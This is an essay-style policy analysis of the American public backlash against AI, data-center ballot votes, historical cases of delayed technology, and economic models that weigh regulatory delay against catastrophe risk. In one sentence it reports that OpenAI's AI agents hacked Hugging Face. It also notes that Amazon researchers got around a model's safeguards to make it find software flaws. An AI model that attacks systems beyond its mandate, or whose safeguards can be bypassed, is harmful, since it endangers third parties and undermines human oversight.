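The size of the majority depends on the question. A week later, nearly 80% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll favored slowing or stopping AI development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a week. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slowing down to understand the safety risks better, and about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took neither side. In October, AP's *Most Americans think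 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast".

These questions did not ask which uses of AI people wanted slowed, and people judge the uses differently. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). But 57% expected it to be good for medical research, and 16% expected it to be bad (*AI Topline*). A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found optimism about scientific advances alongside a wish to slow AI development without stopping it.

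AI experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on medical care. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on it over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, so they knew the technology but also had a stake in it, and many may have known little about hospitals. In a March 2026 poll, the public was almost evenly split on AI in health care, with 43% expecting more good than harm and 45% more harm than good (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

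People can also want more regulation without being hostile to AI. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Even among people who expected AI's overall impact to be very positive, 43% said "too little".

People who distrust AI keep using it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who had used it to research something rose from 37% to 51%. In New Hampshire, the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 44% to 59% in about seven months while opinion of AI worsened slightly, according to NHPR's *Poll* (2026). Use might have grown faster without the hostility, and some of these workers may have had to use it. But if the public were refusing AI on a large scale, use should have fallen.

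### What each objection could slow

In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. Given three possible reasons, 72% of the opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI was not on the list, so the poll doesn't measure how common it was. Companies could meet many of the stated objections by paying for their own power and water. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, tested two messages about data centers. A call to build them while protecting consumers got a net score of +44, and a call to slow or stop building them got +4.

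Fear of job losses would slow uses of AI that replace workers. In the same March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. A hospital that wants to employ fewer radiologists can expect more resistance than one that buys software to write doctors' notes. Slower adoption would also have some benefits for workers. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) describes a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which public skepticism and regulation keep AI from spreading everywhere, and the effects on jobs stay manageable.

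Distrust of companies is harder to deal with. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power", and 78% said yes. When asked the same about "make scientific and medical advancements", 71% said yes. At least 49% therefore said yes to both, so talking more about cures may do little to win these people over. Their distrust could slow tools that depend on patients sharing their records, and it adds to support for rules on frontier models.

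Most patients seem willing to accept AI in medicine if a person stays involved. Quinnipiac asked people who should read their scan if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both, 14% only a human and 3% only the AI. Those preferences are compatible with the Swedish approach to mammograms, in which radiologists work with AI, but not with software that reads scans alone. Staff also object to particular tools, as American nurses did when they marched against faulty alerts.

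The public is most hostile to AI in education, where 64% of poll respondents expected it to do more harm than good in March, up from 54% a year earlier. New York and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI that autumn. The polls can't show that public opinion caused those restrictions, but backlash is more plausibly limiting AI use already in education than in science or medicine.

### The November votes

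On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against development. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners for backing a $1 billion Meta data center. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

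These places were not a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But the result fits an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community. Opposition also crosses party lines. Long (2026) found in *Trump's AI push collides with data center backlash* that 13 of 20 communities voting on bans or pauses were in Republican-led districts.

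The largest effect may come from Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising a moratorium on data centers until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Greg Abbott, the governor she defeated, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt permits for data centers. Goldman Sachs calculated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

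Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, expected longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. But she cautioned that efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or "struggled to advance", Cameron reports. Communities had by then enacted roughly 400 moratoriums and bans, which pause or block construction, according to Long.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded on November 16 that the way companies build data centers "is not working for people". According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres*, he also said people saw the industry as offering them a cure for cancer and cheaper products in exchange for losing all control over the future, which he called "a terrible sales pitch".

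### From a data center to a patient

For a vote against a data center to cost a patient, a pupil or a scientist anything, several things have to happen:

1. The vote stops the data center.
2. The company does not build the same capacity somewhere else.
3. It ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have had.
4. Hospitals, schools or laboratories then get less AI, or worse AI, or have to pay more for it.
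5. They would have used what they lost to do some good.

The second step is doubtful because companies blocked in one state may be able to build in another. As Altman put it, "we have a giant country". Dan Ives, an analyst known for optimism about technology companies, expects that 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned American data centers will not be built. The loss could be larger if Texas keeps its moratorium. If states holding 45% of planned capacity blocked a third of it, and companies rebuilt two-thirds of the blocked part elsewhere, they would lose 5% of the planned additions, and their existing data centers would keep running.

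The third step fails if something else would have limited the company anyway. Aliaga notes that builders already had serious trouble getting power, permits and financing. In Europe, electricity grid capacity rather than public feeling limits data centers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*. If a site could not have got electricity for years, a vote against it causes no delay during those years.

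Many medical tools also need so little computing power that a shortage would hardly affect them. In the Nairobi clinics, for example, the savings on antibiotics would exceed the cost of the language model even if a shortage doubled its price. Schools and university laboratories with fixed budgets might do worse, because businesses could outbid them for computing power.

The link between public backlash and delay is strongest for research that depends on the next generation of frontier models, because training them takes enormous amounts of power. One Texas site, Nexus Hubbard, is meant to have 6,400 megawatts and to serve mostly Anthropic. If losing such sites delayed a new model by a year, discoveries that depend on it could also come a year later. The delay would affect mathematicians sooner than patients, who also have to wait for drug trials.

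Anger about data centers could also delay AI's benefits if it leads to a national limit on AI models. Ten days after the election, two staff members of Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against data centers, called for slowing advanced AI itself in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026). A national limit would affect every laboratory that wanted to use the models, wherever the computers were. Supporters would say that the danger of advanced AI justifies such a limit, but local harms such as the electricity bills in Piqua would not be enough to justify it.

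### Fear of AI and fear of a disaster

Some people think alarm about AI is itself dangerous. Newton argues that the September calls for a slowdown overlooked the patients who would die waiting. Altman doesn't go that far, but he has expressed regret for making AI seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. The combined argument is that frightening claims turn the public against AI in general, hostile voters and patients then hold back useful tools, and people die whom those tools could have saved.

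Others fear that too few rules will lead to a much worse backlash. Anthropic argued in *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) that governments that wait too long may end up with hasty, badly designed rules that slow progress without preventing harm. In *The growing AI backlash*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus already blames the backlash partly on an "utter lack of responsible regulation". Some AI leaders have privately discussed a possible public "revolt" after a catastrophe, according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026).

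The second argument depends on how much a rule lowers the chance of a disaster. Suppose that without rules there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would freeze medical AI for ten years. Rules that delay everything by one year but cut the chance to 5% prevent an expected 1.5 years of freeze, so they save time overall. If they cut the chance only to 15%, they prevent an expected half year of freeze, which is less than the delay they cause.

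Both arguments could be true, since people might panic over false alarms and over real disasters. But they lead to different predictions. If warnings drive hostility, opinion should worsen after prominent warnings, and people who heard them should become less willing to use medical AI. Researchers could test this by showing warnings to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about AI that reads medical scans. If a lack of rules is the problem, reactions to accidents should be milder where good rules were already in force.

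The polls give the first argument little support so far. In September, 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but the share who thought AI was bad for society had risen only three points since August, which could be chance. People may also have been reacting to events. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and Claims Journal counts this among the incidents that made people fear a catastrophe.

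Stanford HAI's international figures weakly support the second argument. People in Southeast Asia are among the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it, while only 31% of Americans trust theirs. Trust in regulators may make people more optimistic, but fast economic growth could increase both trust and optimism.

Thalidomide is the best historical example in favor of early rules, because a disaster under weak rules led to much stricter ones. Three later examples support early rules less clearly.

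### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. American utilities did not order another reactor for about three decades.

The accident does not account for all of those missing reactors, because the industry was already in trouble. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and construction costs were rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, some of them before the accident.

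Part of the harm can be measured more directly. After the accident, federal inspections became stricter, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down two large nuclear plants over safety concerns. In *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017), the economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near those plants, and babies born in the most affected areas weighed less. The study does not account for any accidents that the shutdowns prevented.

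President Carter's commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that nuclear regulations had become so voluminous that they could get in the way of safety, and that regulators had paid too little attention to operator training. A valve had stuck open during the accident, and the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. A short rule requiring companies to share such failures might have done more good than many of the long ones.

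### Genetically modified crops and Golden Rice

The European backlash against genetically modified crops began even though the crops had caused no disaster. American shipments of modified soybeans arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. European governments blocked new approvals of modified crops from 1998 to 2004.

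Early rules did not prevent a backlash against genetically modified crops in Europe, which had required approval for them since 1990. The United States relied on lighter rules, yet its farmers came to grow modified varieties on most of their corn and soybean land with much less public opposition. However, American shoppers mostly did not know they were eating these crops, because no national law required labels until 2022. European distrust came partly from regulators' failure over mad cow disease in beef, so rules may not help if people have just seen officials get something important wrong.

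The best-known example of a delayed benefit is Golden Rice, which scientists modified to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. The inventors published the first version in 2000. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, after years of opposition that included activists destroying a test field, but a court revoked the approval in 2024.

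*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. The estimate assumed that farmers could have been growing the rice since 2002, which was probably too early, because the first version contained little beta-carotene and a much better one was not ready until 2005. Breeders then had trouble getting good harvests from one line and had to switch to another. If technical problems caused half the delay, opponents would be responsible for roughly half the loss, which would still be about 700,000 years of life.

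The backlash delayed Golden Rice partly through regulation. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blamed the approval system for holding it up by years. Of the three cases, this one best supports people who worry about public alarm, because opponents delayed a useful product without evidence that it had hurt anyone.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a modified virus to carry a working gene into the liver. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days after the injection.

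The trial already had to follow strict rules, and federal officials had reviewed it in advance. But the FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. Other teams had also failed to report problems promptly. When the National Institutes of Health checked trials that used this type of virus, it found that researchers had done so for only 39 of 691 serious problems.

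The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and investors and young scientists left the field. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Nobody has a good estimate of how many patients the reaction harmed, because the science also had serious problems. In a French trial that had restored the immune systems of boys born without working ones, several of the boys developed leukemia from 2002 onward. James Wilson, who had led the institute behind Gelsinger's trial, used the time to return to the laboratory, where he helped find safer viruses, including one that doctors now use to treat babies with spinal muscular atrophy.

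Researchers were ignoring the existing reporting rules, so another law passed before 1999 would probably not have saved Gelsinger, though enforcing those rules might have. The closest equivalent in medical AI would be a company that knew its scan reader was missing tumors and did not tell the hospitals using it.

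## Economic models that weigh delay against harm

When Frances Kelsey first held up thalidomide, the FDA did not know that it caused birth defects. Lawmakers likewise have to judge whether the loss from a rule is greater than the harm it averts (premise 3 of the case against a rule) before anyone knows the size of that harm. The formula for the loss from a delay subtracts the deaths that review prevents, which requires knowing that number. Economists have built models for cases where nobody knows it yet.

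### Waiting a year to find out

Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for the next ten years, and there is a 10% chance that it also does serious harm. By waiting one year, a regulator can learn for certain whether it will do that harm.

If nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use, allowing it now brings benefits of 100 and a 10% chance of some total harm *H* over the ten years. On average that is worth 100 − 0.1*H*. If the regulator waits, there is a 90% chance that the technology proves safe and brings nine years of benefits, and a 10% chance that the regulator keeps it out. That is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Waiting is better when

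81 > 100 − 0.1*H*, or *H* > 190,

which is 19 a year.

Now suppose that people can stop using the technology after a year. Allowing it brings 10 in the first year, with a 10% chance of one year's harm *h*. After that, the regulator has the same information and the same choices as one who waited. Waiting is better only when

81 > 10 − 0.1*h* + 81, or *h* > 100.

With the same odds and benefits, the yearly harm needed to justify waiting is more than five times as large if people can withdraw the technology later. If the harm would be 50 a year, the regulator should hold back a technology that nobody can withdraw, because allowing it now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 81. It should allow one that people can withdraw, which is worth 86 now.

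The case for waiting depends on whether people can stop using the technology, even when the injuries it causes are permanent. If a patient dies because of faulty software, the hospital can still switch it off before the next patient arrives. But it has to act promptly, and many hospitals were slow to replace Epic's first sepsis model. If users take until the end of the third year to stop, the harm needed to justify waiting falls from 100 a year to 40.

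### Adoption sector by sector

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If this "disaster" happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't go back to the old one.

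Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* the chance that it strikes in a given year if so, and *η* the chance that a sector gets stuck. It is then best for a sector to switch when

this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × cost of being stuck.

In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, so a sector that switches has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in the first year. Even in the least dangerous sector, being stuck costs the equivalent of 50 years' output. That sector should therefore switch only if the new technology is at least 25% more productive.

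As years pass without a disaster, people have less reason to expect one. In the example, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and others follow at an increasing pace until all have switched after about 40 years. If they had all switched at once and the disaster had struck, about half would have been unable to switch back.

The example probably overstates how slow the start would be for many uses of AI. It assumes that the two technologies begin equally productive and that the new one pulls ahead by only 0.6% a year, so under the formula no sector switches for about 18 years. If the new technology had started out 30% more productive, some sectors would have switched immediately.

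In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in a new technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If productivity grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The model assumes that damage is proportional to productivity, so damage grows faster too. With the future discounted at 4% a year, damage that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year has a total present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. With growth of 3.8%, the total is 500. Someone who expects enormous benefits for a very long time also loses little by starting a few years late.

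This result depends on harm growing as AI becomes more capable. That is plausible for a frontier model, since one that gets better at designing drugs may also get better at designing poisons. It is much less plausible for an AI that reads medical scans, which should miss fewer tumors as it improves.

Companies left to themselves would adopt a new technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A uniform tax would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date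 and letting the others use it. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than none, but they don't establish which sectors it should cover.

### Going back in medicine, teaching and research

A hospital can switch off an AI scan reader in an afternoon. But if its radiologists have become worse at reading scans without it, as may have happened to the Polish doctors with colonoscopy, its patients would suffer for a while afterwards.

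Acemoglu and Lensman use teaching as an example of a change that may be permanent. Once chatbots are in secondary schools, they say, it may be impossible to remove them even if they clearly harm learning. New York and Los Angeles later took chatbots off school devices, but a city can't stop pupils from using them at home.

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded. The argument for delaying decisions that can't be reversed is therefore strongest when applied to releasing a dangerous model for download, and fairly weak when applied to hosted models and AI that reads medical scans.

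### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which harms appear only in real use. In that case, a regulator who waits a year learns nothing about the danger and loses a year of benefits.

It can then be worth adopting even a technology that looks harmful on balance. Suppose the benefits are again 10 a year for ten years, but there is a 40% chance of harm worth 30 a year. The first year brings an average loss of 2. But if that year reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can stop using it if it is, there is a 60% chance of nine more good years, worth 54 on average. Trying the technology is therefore worth 52, but a regulator who insists on evidence first will wait forever, because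 the evidence comes only from use. If nobody could withdraw the technology, allowing it would bring an average loss of 20, and the regulator should keep it out.

In Gans's model, a small pilot is a weaker compromise than it seems, because the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of places that use the technology. If a tenth of hospitals try a tool with a 10% chance of being harmful, a year in which no harm is discovered lowers that chance only to about 9%. The model understates how well pilots detect common harms, which a well-run trial can find in a few clinics. It is more accurate for rare harms, such as the side effects of practolol.

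Gans accepts that testing in advance can work well for drugs and medical treatments, but thinks it works less well where people change their behavior in response. A school trial might show that chatbots make pupils harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A short trial can also miss harm. The six-week program in Benin City, for example, was too short to show whether pupils would come to depend on the chatbot.

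If a technology's harms appear only once it is in use, lawmakers can still make companies pay for them afterwards. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models a harmful technology with an untested rival and finds that liability generally works better than a tax, a ban on use or a ban on research.

If regulators tax a program that reads medical scans because it misses some tumors, hospitals may switch to an untested, untaxed program that could be worse. If hospitals and makers had to pay for tumors that either program missed, they would have a reason to worry about the new one too. Bans do worse in the model partly because further research can sometimes make a harmful technology's benefits exceed its damage.

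Liability works less well when a company can't pay for the harm. A start-up worth $5 million has little financial reason to prevent damage of $500 million. Gans's model includes a limit on what companies can pay, and liability still performs better. But the model also assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of a single technical advance, so the result is weak evidence about catastrophes.

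Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that people learn about a technology both as time passes and as they use it. They favor a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from society's, no other rule does better in the worst case. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows is usually waiting for evidence or has private bad news, and society benefits from its caution too. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion, so it gives less support to a cap on software that hospitals can switch off.

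### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

Comparing benefits with harms is harder if the possible harm is the death of everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

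yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth from AI.

At first, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is below 10%. As people grow richer, they value survival more and extra consumption less. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the left side then reaches 10%.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12%, so they should never begin. Jones says the 1% and 2% risk figures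 are "completely made up".

In a second model, society decides whether to accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for AI's benefits, and the answer depends heavily on whether AI lengthens lives. When the value of extra money falls quickly as wealth grows, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. It rises this much because a second century of life may be worth nearly as much as the first, while more money adds little for someone who is already rich.

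The best reason for accepting a dangerous AI is therefore medical, but Jones's model treats growth, cures and danger as parts of one technology. If safer AI could provide most of the cures, accepting the risk would bring much less benefit. None of the medical trials so far has come close to halving the death rate. Jones also leaves out safety research and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot be reduced further.

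### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) extends the medical argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

They have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that works as intended would cure aging. Everyone would then have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises expected lifespan when

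(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would cure aging. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. For them, 40 years of expected life count as about 18 and 1,400 years as only about 33, so the threshold falls to about 44%.

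The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes, so waiting is worthwhile. By Bostrom's formula, without discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best wait is about eight months.

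In most versions of Bostrom's model, the best delay is short. He suggests moving quickly until a superintelligence is ready and then perhaps pausing before fully releasing it, because researchers can learn the most about its safety once they have the system to test. Old and sick people would gain the most from an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting.

Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He showed in 2003 that counting future generations could justify very long delays. But a pause could come too early, move development into military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

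In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. Bostrom openly leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström fears that policymakers will act on the part he published first. Häggström also thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey to support this. Bostrom does allow for some aversion to gambling with one's life, which makes the best delay somewhat longer.

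Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer. Bostrom's paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness but does not discuss consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took the risk.

### Pacing when safety research may fail

In Bostrom's model, the best length of delay depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The two promises are to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to no more than about 1% and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

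Gan's scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. To stay under the risk ceiling, safety research must cut the final model's monthly risk by a factor of 57, which takes nearly six halvings. If a lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17 divided by 30), no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

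A lab could do its safety research first and then follow its original development schedule. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. At the lowest safety research productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years. A hospital that relied on the lab's model would need another one during that time. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version of the plan reduces customers' loss to 4.1% of the five-year value.

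A lab can also improve safety without delaying better models, by moving computing power from customer services to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that giving up about two months' worth of services during the 18 months would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Doctors and pupils would get less use of current models, but discoveries that depend on better ones would not be delayed.

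Labs may not slow down voluntarily. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing developers. In the model, faster safety progress makes developers more likely to pace themselves, but they may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI itself.

### Measured and assumed inputs

The numbers in these models range from official statistics to pure guesses:

| Model | Input | Value | Basis |
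|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Remaining lifespan | 40 years | Population statistics |
| Gan | Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Records of past growth |
| Jones | Value of a year of life | 6 years' consumption | Estimates of how people trade money against risk of death |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Extra growth from the new technology | 0.6 or 1.8 points a year | A consulting firm's forecast |
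| Acemoglu and Lensman | Chance that a disaster is coming | 20% | Twice the median extinction risk in a survey of AI experts |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Chance that a sector gets stuck | 50% | Assumption |
| Bostrom | Lifespan after a successful launch | 1,400 years | Real death rates of young adults, assumed to last for life |
| Gan | Time for safety research to halve the risk | 2.9 months at full effort | Fitted to forecasters' judgments |
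| Jones | Yearly chance of extinction | 1% or 2% | Invention |

Changing the least certain inputs can reverse the answer. In Jones's first model, for example, raising the invented yearly risk from 1% to 2% can cut the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. For frontier models, then, these calculations can show what someone would have to believe to accept or reject premise 3, but not whether it is true.

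Researchers can measure much of what the waiting example requires for software that reads scans. Trials can estimate the software's benefits and common faults, and recall and upgrade records can show how quickly hospitals stop using a bad version. Hospitals could also switch the software off for a week at a time and check how well their radiologists read scans without it.

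## Safeguards that cost legitimate users less

The argument for rejecting all regulation depends on premise 4, that no other rule would prevent the harm with a smaller loss. A single lighter rule that works in a given field disproves the premise for that field. By late 2026, governments and companies had proposed or tried several lighter rules.

### Strict on models, fast on medicines

In June 2026 Amodei proposed stricter rules for the most powerful AI models and quicker approval for the products they help create. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the government judged the risk unacceptable, it could block the release or reverse it. It could use this power only against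 those four dangers, so it couldn't block a model for giving poor medical advice.

On the second track, agencies such as the FDA would prepare to approve AI-assisted drugs and other products faster. Amodei fears that regulators will miss the dangers of AI itself while delaying what it produces.

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought it was too early for binding rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. It instead supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview has since made the risks clear enough for binding tests.

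The main objection, which the Cato Institute makes to all rules on models, is that they burden every use at once. If officials block a model because it is too good at hacking, a hospital that wanted to use it to summarize records loses it too. This is roughly what happened when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. According to the news site DIGIT, Anthropic said the order came after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic added that other models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order took the model away from users but did little to reduce the danger.

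Amodei's tests might prevent such a mistake if the testers had to show that a model adds to the dangers people already face from other models. The loss from blocking a new model is also limited, because a hospital can usually keep using the old one. A bigger worry may be that the tests and the faster approvals need separate laws and different agencies, so Congress could require the tests and never speed up approvals.

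### A hospital chatbot and a hacking tool

Suppose a hospital and a criminal build products on the same model. The hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions about their medicines, and the criminal's tool breaks into company networks.

A use-based rule works well for the chatbot. Regulators can test it on realistic patient cases and may find that it recommends a painkiller without asking about kidney disease. Tests of the underlying model alone could easily miss this, because the fault may lie in the hospital's instructions. Such a rule does little about the hacking tool, because its maker won't apply for clearance and the laws against breaking into computers mostly help after an attack.

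A model-based rule can apply to a model with hacking ability before anyone uses it to build a hacking tool. But the rule can't distinguish a criminal's tool from an identical one that a security firm uses with its client's permission. It also doesn't cover a small model trained specifically for hacking if that model falls below the computing threshold.

A 2022 British policy paper said the country should "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", through existing regulators. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government had already admitted these regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping duties. ChatGPT's release later that year raised fears that this approach was not enough. Britain set up an institute to monitor the risks of advanced models, and a new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful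 ones, but it had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. They recommend keeping the rules on uses and adding a flexible regulator for the most advanced models.

This combination suits the two products. The hospital's regulator would check the chatbot, and the model's developer would have to deal with the hacking ability. The developer could control who may use the model for what, without weakening it for everyone.

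### Project Glasswing

Staged access means giving a capable model first, or only, to vetted users. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners and organizations were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. OpenBSD's maintainers repaired it before Anthropic announced it.

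By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best tools, but only about 200 organizations were in the program. The program also protects people outside it, because a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it.

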